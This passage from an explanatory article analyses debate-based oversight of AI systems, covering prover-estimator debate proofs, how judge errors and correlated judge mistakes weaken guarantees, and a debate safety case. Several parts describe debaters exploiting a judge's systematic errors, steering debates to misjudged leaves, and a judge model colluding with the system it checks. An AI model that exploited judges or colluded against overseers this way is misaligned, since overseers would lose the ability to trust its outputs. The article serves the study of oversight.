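2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Each can depend on the answers to the earlier ones, so he also states how his doubts go together.
4. A random draw that both sides trust makes each subclaim true or false according to Bob's probabilities. A fixed rule, such as AND or a majority vote, turns these answers into a verdict on the current claim.
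5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim at the next level.

At level 0, Alice says once more whether Bob's probability is too low or too high, and the judge decides the leaf. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the leaf, so Alice can't adapt the evidence to the path she took. The judge decides nothing else. (In the simplified version that Brown-Cohen and Irving published in 2025, the judge also checks at every level whether Bob's probabilities are consistent.)

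Alice makes the argument, but she also chooses the path through it because she is looking for mistakes in Bob's probabilities. She has to say whether his probability for a claim is too high or too low before she sees his probabilities for its subclaims.

### The rewards

The rewards use a factor r = 1/ρ. Let p_k be Bob's probability for the current claim at level k, and let a be +1 if Alice says p_k is too low, −1 if she says it is too high, and 0 if she says it is about right.

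| Stage | Alice's reward |
|---|---|
| Start | r^(d+1) if a random draw with probability p_d matches her answer, otherwise 0 |
| Level k, from d to 1 | r^k · a · (v − p_k), where v is 1 if the drawn verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false" |
| Leaf | a · (j − p_0), where j is 1 if the judge accepts the leaf and 0 if not |

Bob's reward is minus Alice's total.

The rewards between the start and the leaf compare Bob's probabilities with each other. If Bob gives a claim 40% but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 70%, Alice earns 0.3 · r^k on average for saying "too low" and loses the same amount for saying "too high". Each level counts ρ times as much as the one above it, and the leaf counts most.

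### A debate with numbers

Suppose Alice correctly claims that a library function handles empty input. She offers three pieces of evidence, the documentation, a test run and the source code, and any two of them are enough. All three support her. She can back up the test run with three separate logs, all genuine, and again any two are enough. Each split is a majority vote over three true subclaims, so ρ = 1.5, r = 2/3 and d = 2. (This example, like the other calculations below that name no source, comes from none.)

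Bob lies about the root and gives it only 40%. To stay consistent, he gives each piece of evidence 60% and says that whenever one is wrong, exactly one other is wrong too. The majority is then right 40% of the time. Alice picks the test run. Bob is now more truthful, giving each log 90% and treating the logs as independent.

| Stage | Bob's probability for the claim | Implied by his next answers, or decided by the judge | Alice's average reward |
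|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | – | 0.296 × 0.40 = 0.119 |
| Level 2, the function | 40% | 40% | 0.444 × 0 = 0 |
| Level 1, the test run | 60% | 97.2% | 0.667 × 0.372 = 0.248 |
| Leaf, one log | 90% | true | 1 × 0.10 = 0.100 |

Alice earns 0.467 in total. If Bob had given every true claim 100%, she would have earned only the starting reward of 0.296, so Bob lost 0.171 by lying. He could have hidden the lie better by staying consistent at every level, with 73% for each log, but Alice would still have earned 0.385, more than the starting reward.

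### What an honest prover earns

Theorem 6.1 of the revised paper has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness covers questions for which Alice has a ρ-stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it. If each of these conditions holds on all but a fraction γ of questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of them an honest Alice earns on average at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

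In the proof, Alice always bets on the truth, saying "too low" about true claims and "too high" about false ones. She then picks the subclaim where Bob's probability is furthest from the truth. Let ε_k be Bob's error about the claim at level k, so ε_k is 0.6 if he gives a true claim 40%. By stability, Bob's probabilities for the subclaims can make the verdict wrong with probability at most ρ·ε_(k−1). Alice's reward at level k is therefore at least

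r^k(ε_k − ρ·ε_(k−1)) = r^k·ε_k − r^(k−1)·ε_(k−1),

because r·ρ = 1. What she may lose at one level is exactly what she gains at the next, so the terms cancel in sequence:

(r^d·ε_d − r^(d−1)·ε_(d−1)) + … + (r·ε_1 − ε_0) + ε_0 = r^d·ε_d.

The last ε_0 is her reward when the judge decides the leaf correctly. Adding the starting reward gives

r^(d+1)(1 − ε_d) + r^d·ε_d,

which is never below r^(d+1). By lying about the root, Bob reduces the starting reward by r^(d+1)·ε_d, but pays r^d·ε_d further down, which is ρ times as much.

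The sum printed in the paper appears to contain a slip. It counts Bob's gains instead of Alice's, and its bottom term adds an error with index 0. That term should subtract the error of Bob's last estimate, which has index 1 in the paper's numbering. With that change, the terms cancel and the stated result follows.

### What a dishonest prover earns

Soundness says that for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

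P[Alice's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

If Alice is right about 60% of the questions, for example, she earns at most 60% of the honest reward, plus η. For questions of length n, Bob needs on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² steps, so a smaller η requires more computation. Each step may call Alice's own model.

Bob achieves this with probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, even if he doesn't know the truth. Suppose one of nine subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be false, so he gives each an 8/9 probability of being true. Alice picks a subclaim and says 8/9 is too low. If it is a leaf, the judge accepts it in eight debates out of nine, and Alice earns 1/9 each time. In the ninth she loses 8/9, so her average is zero. Saying "too high" also gives her an average of zero.

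The general proof builds such probabilities through a series of corrections. Bob starts by treating all 2^q patterns of answers as equally likely. If a short test that uses Alice's model can distinguish his probabilities from the true answers by at least δ, averaged over the questions, he shifts his probabilities in the direction the test indicates. This method is online gradient descent, and a standard result shows that no such test remains after at most about 9·2^q/δ² corrections. Alice's bets are tests of this kind, so she can then gain at most about 2δ per level. Setting δ to roughly η/(2d) keeps her total gain from Bob's errors below about η. Her only other gain is the starting reward, where a false answer earns her almost nothing because she also can't tell Bob's probability for the root from the truth.

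The bound on Bob's computation grows quickly. Going from three subclaims per split to nine multiplies q·2^(3q) by about 790,000. For nine subclaims, depth 4 and ρ = 3, the honest reward is 1/243. If η is a tenth of that, the proof allows for about two trillion corrections per level. This is a worst-case upper limit, and a trained estimator might need far fewer.

Nobody can run the procedure, because each correction compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that finding him this way takes exponential time. It thinks this is probably unavoidable and asks researchers to prove that or find a counterexample.

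Bob also has to know what Alice knows. A commenter under the 2025 post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Geoffrey Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as they would if they were copies of one model. If Bob can also see Alice's thoughts or context, Irving thinks she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. If Alice is a stronger model, this no longer holds.

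Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two parts into a result about training. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy and the other gives the best reply. In an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly if η and the distance from an exact equilibrium are each at most ε/ρ^(d+1), and if questions without a suitable argument lower an honest Alice's average reward by at most 2ε/ρ^(d+1). To get below 5% wrong answers at ρ = 3 and depth 4, η and the distance from equilibrium must each be about 0.00004 or less, while the reward at a single leaf can be almost 1. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against a strategy close to his best reply.

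### Why safety doesn't depend on stability

The soundness proof does not use stability. Bob can hold down a dishonest Alice's reward however unstably she splits her claims, even if she chooses subclaims that nobody can answer. But he can also hold down an honest Alice's reward if her arguments are unstable.

Suppose every split in an honest argument is an AND of nine true subclaims, the depth is 4, and the debate's designer has assumed ρ = 3. Bob gives the true root claim a probability of 0. He says that exactly one of the nine subclaims is false, so each gets 8/9. When Alice picks one, he divides his 1/9 doubt about it equally among its own nine subclaims, and he repeats this at each level down to the leaf. He never contradicts himself, and at the leaf he is wrong by only 1/6,561. Alice earns only that amount, whereas a stable argument would have guaranteed her 1/243.

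Without stability, a developer therefore loses correct answers the models could have given, but doesn't reward false ones. The developer can detect this because Alice's average reward will fall short of 1/ρ^(d+1). Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using that reward to tell whether training has worked.

The designer could instead assume ρ = 9, but this reduces the honest reward to 1/59,049. Even a single unstable split can force this choice, and UK AISI expects most computations in practice to have at least one unstable point. In the mixed tree with three pooling levels and one AND of nine, a factor shared by all levels must be 1/9. If each level had its own factor, the starting reward could be almost 1/52, but the designer would have to know in advance which level will contain the AND.

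### The cost of the judge's errors

Both proofs treat the judge's verdict as the truth. The paper doesn't say what happens if the judge is wrong at a leaf, but the rewards make it possible to work this out. (The rest of this part is an inference from the formulas, except where it names a source.)

If the judge gets each leaf wrong with probability e, the full error affects the expected leaf reward, because that reward isn't multiplied by r. Suppose an honest Alice brings the judge a true leaf to which Bob assigns a probability of 100%. She bets on the truth, as in the proof, and her expected reward is (1−e) − 1 = −e. A dishonest Alice who reaches the same leaf says that Bob's 100% is too high, and her expected reward is e.

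An honest Alice is now sure of only 1/ρ^(d+1) − e, and one who always lies can earn up to η + e. If η is negligible, honesty pays more as long as

e < ½ · 1/ρ^(d+1).

The table applies this to splits with nine subclaims at depth 4. Its last column is for debaters who adapt to a judge with a known rate of random error.

| Rule at each split | ρ | Honest reward 1/ρ⁵ | Highest leaf error, debaters bet as in the proofs | Highest leaf error, debaters adapt to known random errors |
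|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all nine true | 1.8 | 1/19 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| Majority, six of nine true | 3 | 1/243 | 0.21% | 1.2% |
| AND, all nine true | 9 | 1/59,049 | 0.00085% | 0.015% |

The limits in the fourth column are stricter by a factor of ρ than the condition e < 1/(2ρ^d), which keeps the root on the correct side of one half. The extra factor comes from the starting reward, r^(d+1). A designer could remove most of this factor by raising the starting reward to almost r^d, but Bob would then lose almost nothing by lying about the root.

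The last column assumes that the judge's errors are random, that e is the same at every leaf and that both debaters know e. Alice can then say "about right" whenever Bob's error at level k is at most ρ^k·e, because the judge's errors could hide an error of that size. This reduces her worst loss from e to e/ρ. Bob can predict the judge's answers instead of the truth, giving true leaves 1−e and false ones e. Since he decides how his doubts combine, he can keep this small doubt from growing on the way up to the root. A liar then gains only e/ρ^(d+1), and honesty is the better strategy as long as e is below 1/(ρ^d + 1).

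If the errors are systematic, averages over all leaves no longer matter. If Alice can steer the debate to a leaf that the judge always gets wrong, she can earn a reward of up to 1. At ρ = 3 and depth 4, a reward of 1 is 243 times the honest reward, so a dishonest Alice who gets it in one debate out of 243 already earns as much as an honest one.

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked whether Bob could protect himself from a biased judge by predicting the judge's answers. Steiner doubts it, because a person's answers to different claims may be inconsistent, so Alice could force Bob either to disagree with the judge or to contradict himself. This is difficult for Bob partly because he has to give a probability for each claim before he knows how Alice will split it. If one way of splitting a claim leads to leaves the judge accepts and another leads to leaves the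 judge rejects, no single probability fits both.

Irving replied that biased judgments might give the wrong answer even if someone examined the whole tree. If so, improving the debate can't be the only remedy, although some protocols may tolerate certain kinds of systematic error.

The judge's errors also make Alice's average reward less informative about her honesty. Suppose she earns 0.0040 on average against a well-trained Bob, with ρ = 3, depth 4 and negligible η. If the judge is perfect, she must be right on at least 97% of the questions. If the judge is wrong at 0.1% of the leaves, up to 0.0010 of her reward may come from the judge's mistakes, and the same average shows only that she is right on at least 73%.

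### What Barnes thinks is still unsolved

Beth Barnes, who had described the obfuscated arguments problem with Christiano in 2020, commented on the 2025 post. Barnes was impressed by the technical work, especially the formal setting in which the researchers could prove something meaningful. But Barnes found the paper's title "a bit misleading" and thought the work shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts.

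Jacob Pfau asked why. He suggested that many people should update significantly on the result if obfuscation now affected only completeness. Barnes replied that completeness had always been the problem. The 2020 post was about how to distinguish certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is enough to get soundness. Barnes added that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in that post.

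Barnes sees two ways the problem might still be manageable. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. Alternatively, someone may design a protocol that detects when the debaters would notice a flaw. It would accept the proof of the primality test but not the argument from intervals, and it could accept some long, unstable arguments. It still wouldn't cover what a model has learned but can't put into an argument people understand.

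Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He said his group wanted to see more debate experiments with people, and more datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. In his view, most experiments since the original paper had been too weak to detect the problem, so too little empirical work had gone into its details.

For such an experiment, Barnes prefers well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and wants to know whether they reach the right answer "with very high reliability". Researchers who only want to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving said he had recently made the same point to Pfau, and that this high standard distinguished Barnes's experiments from some of the later ones. The leaf error limits in the table support the stricter standard, because a judge who beats a baseline with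 80% accuracy still makes far more errors than any of them allows.

The 2026 revision, which came after this exchange, meets Barnes's objection to the original definition of stability, but arguments in which errors accumulate still need a very accurate judge. If each claim splits into two, an argument with 32 necessary steps has ρ = 2 and depth 5. The honest reward is then 1/64, and with the bets used in the proofs, the judge can be wrong at no more than 0.8% of the leaves. This requirement is close to the 99% confidence that Barnes and Christiano called probably unreasonable in the physics debates.

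### A first attempt at training

UK AISI listed prover-estimator debate among its open research problems as a method that nobody had tested empirically. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first full test with language models, in which the models did not learn to debate well.

The experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model with about a billion parameters. The judges were two much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0. They checked each leaf several times, and the majority verdict decided the result.

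Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question. After each round, Guan and Hou updated the estimator to lower the Brier score of its probabilities. Every fifth round, they updated the prover by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For comparison, they ran debates on 300 held-out questions without training either model.

The estimator's Brier score avoided some of its worst values early in training but kept fluctuating without steadily improving. Its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Larger Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. The prover's reward stayed near zero, and the estimator's scores still fluctuated heavily. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds.

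In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the leaf had no direct connection to that subclaim. The estimator gave a probability near 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage. When subclaims don't bear on the claim above them, a correct verdict at the leaf is little evidence about the answer at the root.

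Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't automatically become something models can learn by gradient descent, the standard training method. They consider the mismatch structural and not just a matter of scale, but their experiment only weakly supports this stronger claim. The limitations they list include small models, limited computing power, shallow trees and no direct training in how to split a claim well. The experiment also didn't include arguments with hidden flaws, so it doesn't test whether the method copes with obfuscation.

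According to their abstract, the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. The prover barely changed during training, which fits uninformative behaviour better. The training also differed from the game in the theorem because the estimator was trained to match the judge's answers, not to minimise the prover's reward, so the two models weren't playing a zero-sum game.

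Training has gone better with other forms of debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Wells and colleagues from the same year, in which reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

The judge may have been part of the problem in Guan and Hou's experiment. They describe the rewards as noisy and only weakly related to correctness, but they don't report the judges' error rate at the leaves, so we can't check it against the limits above. They assumed that people could easily answer the reading questions and that a strong model could therefore stand in for a human judge. But the judges had to rule on whatever subclaims the prover wrote, and a vague or irrelevant subclaim can be hard to judge even when the original question is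 easy.

For future work, they recommend testing the judge before training anything else. They would start with a small set of leaf claims that a program can check exactly, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, and measure how often the judge's repeated answers agree. Next they would collect well-formed subclaims and train the estimator only on those. After that, they would train the prover and estimator against each other, leaving deep trees with hidden flaws until last.

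## Independent evidence and errors that judges share

A misjudged leaf does less damage if other evidence supports the same claim. In the pull-request debate, the judge may misread the documentation that gives the library's version. But the version also appears in the installation log and in the server's list of packages, and a majority verdict is wrong only if the judge misreads two of the three. If each misreading has an independent probability of 1%, this happens about 0.03% of the time. (Calculations without a named source again come from none.)

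The first preprint on prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, June 2025) uses this idea to prove that stable arguments exist.

### Supported claims

A leaf claim is s-supported if s separate items of evidence have the same correct answer as the claim, and the judge gets each item right with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), whatever the verdicts on the other items. Here n is the length of the original question and ε is a small constant. If ε is 1% and n is 1,000, the judge can be wrong about each item at most 0.00025% of the time.

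The preprint also allows a constant accuracy, such as two thirds, if the number of items grows by a factor proportional to log(n/ε). By Hoeffding's inequality, a majority vote over 233 independent items, each judged with two-thirds accuracy, keeps the error rate within the same 0.00025%.

The proof inserts majority votes into the argument tree, much as von Neumann inserted them between the stages of a machine. Suppose a claim is an AND or an OR of w subclaims. The construction replaces each subclaim with the majority vote of κ versions of it that share no evidence. If each version is wrong with probability at most ε/4n, a large enough κ reduces the majority's probability of error to ε/4nw. The probability that any of the w majorities is wrong is then at most w times that, or ε/4n. This is the same bound that held for each version, so the step can be repeated one level higher in the tree.

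Each version needs κ versions of its own subclaims, so a tree of depth d needs s = κ^d items of evidence for every original leaf. In the proof, κ grows in proportion to c, where n^c is the number of steps needed to check the whole argument. The number of items needed per leaf therefore grows as c^d.

The tree of AND nodes with width 9 and depth 4 has 6,561 true leaves. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of error at each leaf, at least one error is almost certain. Taking the majority of three versions of every subclaim reduces the chance of error from 1% to 0.27% after one level, 0.02% after two and practically zero after four. If the judge's error rate starts above about 3.9%, the error grows instead. With this method, every original leaf needs 3⁴ = 81 independent items of evidence. The judge still decides only one item per debate, but all the others must exist because the debaters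 could have chosen any of them.

Someone might find five or ten independent records of a library version, but is unlikely to find 81. Under the formula in the proof, if ε = 1%, c = 2 and the unspecified constants are 1, κ is about 20 and a leaf at depth 4 needs about 160,000 items. The theorem shows that stable arguments can exist, but it doesn't give a practical way to write one.

The proof relied on the original definition of stability, and the July 2026 revision leaves the theorem out of its main text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still state the idea informally, saying that successful training depends on subclaims with enough evidence behind them.

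The construction doesn't help under the marginal definition. Replacing each subclaim in an AND of nine with a majority of three raises ρ from 9 to 13.5, because each majority has a ρ of 1.5. Over four levels, the permitted leaf error falls to about a fifth of what it was. The improvement from 1% to practically zero came entirely from assuming that the judge's errors are independent.

According to the preprint, nobody can verify this assumption by asking the judge. Suppose the judge accepts all 81 items of evidence for a claim about a library's version. The judge would give the same answers whether the claim is true and the 81 records are independent, or the claim is false and all 81 were copied from one outdated file.

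### How much correlated votes are worth

Statisticians have a simple way to measure the loss from dependence. Take N votes on the same claim, and let φ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The average of the votes then varies as much as the average of

N / (1 + (N−1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes this formula for the effective sample size from Kish (1965). As N grows, the result approaches 1/φ and never exceeds it, so a correlation of only 0.01 makes any number of votes worth at most 100.

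| Error correlation φ | Worth of 10 votes | Worth of 100 votes | Limit for any number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The last three correlations were measured on language models. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. A majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

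When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong. Question difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

People's effective number of votes was between 4.0 and 5.8 on Kohli's three datasets, more than any number of models with these correlations could reach. The comparison favours people, though, because their own majority defined the right answers.

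Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21. Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their three votes were worth 1.41 independent votes, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

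Choosing judges from different companies therefore doesn't make their errors independent. Errors were far less correlated between strong and weak models, at about 0.07. Adding the five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83, but this mixed panel was right on only 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

Both experiments measured how often different judges make the same mistake about one item. An s-supported claim instead requires that one judge's mistakes about different items of evidence be independent. The same formula applies, but the correlation could be higher or lower.

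### Same correlation, different mistakes

Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number of votes doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority. Two hypothetical groups of judges show why. In both, each judge is right 80% of the time and the correlation between judges' errors is 0.25, so each group's votes are worth at most four independent votes.

In the first group, half the claims are easy and nobody gets them wrong. On the other half, each judge independently errs 40% of the time. With enough judges, the majority is right about every claim.

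In the second group, all the judges are wrong about one claim in 17 (5.9%), and each independently errs 15% of the time on the rest. The majority is wrong about the claims that all the judges get wrong, however many judges vote. If these claims were the leaves of an AND with 1,024 true leaves, the majority would misjudge about 60 leaves, and adding judges would not correct them.

For a debate, the important quantity is therefore the share of leaves on which the judge is usually wrong. This share can be too large even when the correlation is very small. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of the items and φ is 0.01. If the correlation comes entirely from leaves whose items the judge always gets wrong, those leaves make up about 0.01% of all leaves. That is twice the 0.005% permitted for the AND with 1,024 leaves, and adding more items doesn't reduce it.

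Using a weaker judge with more items works less well. At an accuracy of two thirds and the same correlation, the share of leaves that the judge always gets wrong can be 0.5%, which is about a hundred times too high.

In experiments, Hossain and colleagues similarly found that when errors were concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find shared mistakes and choose a voting method. In a debate, this can reveal mistakes about leaves that someone can check, but judges may make different mistakes on leaves that nobody can check.

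### Letting a debater overrule the judge

If the judge will always be wrong about some leaves, the debate can instead be designed so that these errors don't decide the result. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) starts from the large computation that a debate is meant to shorten, in which a person answers a question at every leaf of the tree. Theorists usually assume that this computation would give a safe answer if run in full. The computation must then handle human error by itself, which Irving calls "a lot to ask". It needs enough questions to average out random errors and different questions to get around systematic ones.

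He proposes the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. In advance, Bob may mark questions that make up at most a fraction ε of the distribution. Whenever a person answers a marked question during the debate, Bob can replace the answer with any other.

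An honest Bob who knew where people go wrong would mark exactly those questions and correct the answers. If the assumption holds, human error could then no longer let a false statement win. But a dishonest Bob can use the same power to replace correct answers. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice therefore wins only if her argument still holds despite errors on any fraction ε of the questions, so true claims with fragile arguments lose, as they do in prover-estimator debate.

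For example, if every leaf is equally likely in the distribution and ε is 1%, Bob may replace 65 answers in each of the three trees with 6,561 leaves from the discussion of stability. He can overturn the AND tree, which takes one wrong leaf, and the tree of majorities with six of nine subclaims true, which takes 16. Alice wins on the tree of majorities with all nine true, because overturning it takes 625.

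If the 6,561 leaves are instead part of a distribution of one million equally likely questions, Bob may replace 10,000 answers. That is enough to cover every leaf in the tree, so no argument can withstand his changes.

Irving sees the choice of distribution as a serious problem. One option is the distribution of questions that people normally receive. But trained debaters may ask very different questions, and most of these could be among the small fraction that people get wrong. A judge with a good record on ordinary questions would then fail in most debates. The other option is the distribution of questions that debaters bring to the leaves. Developers can observe it by running the trained debaters, but they still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly.

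In practice, Bob can't write down a rule that covers every possible question. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once Bob has seen the question under debate. Cliff says whether to reject a given leaf question, and the developers reset him after each answer so that he can't adapt to the debate. They also test him on random questions from the distribution to check that he doesn't reject too many. This works only if Bob has thought about most of the leaves before the debate starts. Irving doesn't know how to build up the rule during the debate instead, because questions in different parts of a tree can overlap.

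In a comment, Wei Dai asks how anyone could determine ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. Dai also offers a pessimistic analogy in which the person is replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given computer program eventually stops, and the debate is about one program. If the distribution covers all programs equally, the programs relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of it, so Bob can change every oracle answer that matters. Alice can then win only if she can prove her answer without the oracle. Dai's objection assumes that Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question, as he does in the procedure with Cliff.

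Irving replies that more time and larger teams of experts can sometimes produce better answers, which would allow a partial estimate of ε if the distribution is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. He concedes this isn't a great option. It finds the largest error rate that a useful system can tolerate, and the judge's real error rate may be higher. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thinks a single error rate is too simple, because people make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, and make predictable ones when someone manipulates them.

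### Judge error in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. A model imitates human judges during training, and the argument requires limits on the systematic error in people's judgments compared with reality and in the model's judgments compared with people's. If people are wrong about at most 0.1% of the leaves that come up, and the model disagrees with them on at most another 0.1%, the model is wrong about at most 0.2%.

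The sketch sets random errors aside because they should average out during training. This seems too optimistic for prover-estimator debate, the sketch's intended method, where even random errors must stay below about 1.2% at ρ = 3 and depth 4.

To support the first limit, developers could run trial debates. In mathematics, they could compare human judgments with known answers, although people may be less accurate in fields without such answers. There, developers could look for known biases, but they would miss any that nobody has discovered. According to the sketch, nobody yet knows what level of systematic error would be "low enough".

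The second limit could fail if the judge model deliberately misrepresents what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging. Developers might show that the judge model isn't capable of such deception, but the sketch leaves open whether this argument would work for a model capable enough to judge well.

The sketch calls good human input one of the hardest parts of the case. It restricts the system to questions about AI research that involve no value judgments, where people are expected to be less biased. It also suggests giving judges better tools and adding rules that let debaters block claims that people are likely to get wrong, much as Bob can in Irving's proposal.

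Dependence between errors also affects the final check on the system's work. Before anyone uses a research paper written by the system, the developers have a version of the model trained for checking debate the paper several times, and they accept it only if it passes every time. Suppose a false paper has an independent 10% chance of passing each debate. Five debates then let through only 0.001% of false papers. But if the judge has a blind spot that covers 10% of false papers, those papers pass all five debates, and five debates are no better than one.

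## The number of judgments and the choice of depth

Some debates end with a single judgment, while others need hundreds. If all m judgments must be right, and the result may be wrong with probability at most δ, it is enough for each judgment to be wrong with probability at most δ/m. With 20 judgments and δ = 5%, that is 0.25% each. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time, independently, would spoil about 18% of the results. (Calculations without a named source again come from none.)

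In this formula, m counts the judgments the judge actually makes, whereas N in the similar δ/N rule for argument trees counts the leaves an attacker can reach. Asking for fewer judgments therefore saves the judge's time but doesn't limit which leaves the attacker can choose.

If a vote or an average decides the result, extra judgments have the opposite effect, and each one can be less accurate. So the effect of m depends on how the debate's rules combine the judgments.

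### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. In this method, Alice writes out her entire argument, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step and the earlier steps it relies on. It is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows, provided that people always give the same answer to the same question.

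Writing out the whole argument prevents obfuscation, but only if the argument is short enough to write. A tree of width 9 and depth 10 would have about 3.5 billion leaves. Li and colleagues note that writing out such a tree would require only one judgment, but they consider the debaters' work infeasible in most cases.

The paper also covers questions that people answer differently. Its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

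The argument's conclusion must not depend too heavily on small changes in these percentages. Let M be the computation that the argument carries out, O the judge's random answers, and O′ any other set of random answers. M is K-Lipschitz at O if

|P(M says yes with O) − P(M says yes with O′)| < K · (largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any one question).

Suppose 100 people would all answer no to a question, but each now has a 1% chance of answering yes by mistake. The expected share of yes answers rises from 0 to 1%, so K is about 1. If the computation instead tests whether the number of yes answers is odd, the probability of an odd number rises from 0 to 43%, and K is about 100. The researchers consider it almost meaningless to ask people for a result that is so sensitive to error.

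The debate goes through the argument step by step. Alice gives the probability that the next answer is yes, and a random number then determines the answer. To generate it, each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they keep the fractional part of the sum, so neither can bias the result. Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then collects many human answers to that question and compares them with Alice's probability.

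The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time and a dishonest one at most 40%, with a number of judgments proportional to K². K is squared because the probabilities are estimated by sampling. When K is 10, each estimate has to be ten times as precise as when K is 1, which takes a hundred times as many answers. A standard error of one percentage point takes up to 2,500 answers, and a tenth of a point takes up to 250,000. The constants in the proof require far more. With K = 1, the judge would collect about 20 million answers and reject Alice's figure if it was off by a sixth of a percentage point. That is impractical, so the useful part of the theorem is how the number of judgments grows with K.

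These judgments don't all have to be right, and the δ/m rule doesn't apply to them. If a quarter of the raters see no flaw in the study, Alice's 75% is still correct. A shared bias is more serious. Suppose the computation would return yes at least two thirds of the time with the right probabilities, and each of the judge's probabilities is off by less than η. It still returns yes more than half the time if η is at most 1/(6K), which is about 17 percentage points at K = 1 and 0.2 points at K = 81.

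If the judge is always wrong about even one question, the largest difference is 100 points, so the condition guarantees nothing. The researchers leave open whether debate can work when the judge errs on a limited set of questions, chosen either by an adversary or at random.

The theorem guarantees a saving in human work only if K is much smaller than √T. In the tree of width 9 and depth 4 where six of nine subclaims are true at each split, ρ = 3, so K can be as large as ρ⁴ = 81. Its square is 6,561, which is also the number of leaves, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving.

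### Spot checks without an opponent

If the conclusion survives many wrong answers, the judge may not need a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study computations whose output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the human answers change. They argue that because human judgment is error-prone, a conclusion that a few changed answers would overturn isn't very meaningful. For these computations, a single untrusted system can prove its answer to a judge who checks on the order of 1/ε human answers. The strongest version of this result assumes that the system has limited computing power.

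In the tree where all nine subclaims are true at every split, overturning the root takes 625 wrong leaves out of 6,561, or about one in 10.5, so a few dozen random checks would probably find one. In the tree where six of nine are true, 16 wrong leaves are enough, or one in 410. Those 16 are all among the 1,296 leaves that Alice needs to be true, so checking leaves at random from the whole tree is wasteful. If the judge checks only the 1,296, one in 81 is wrong.

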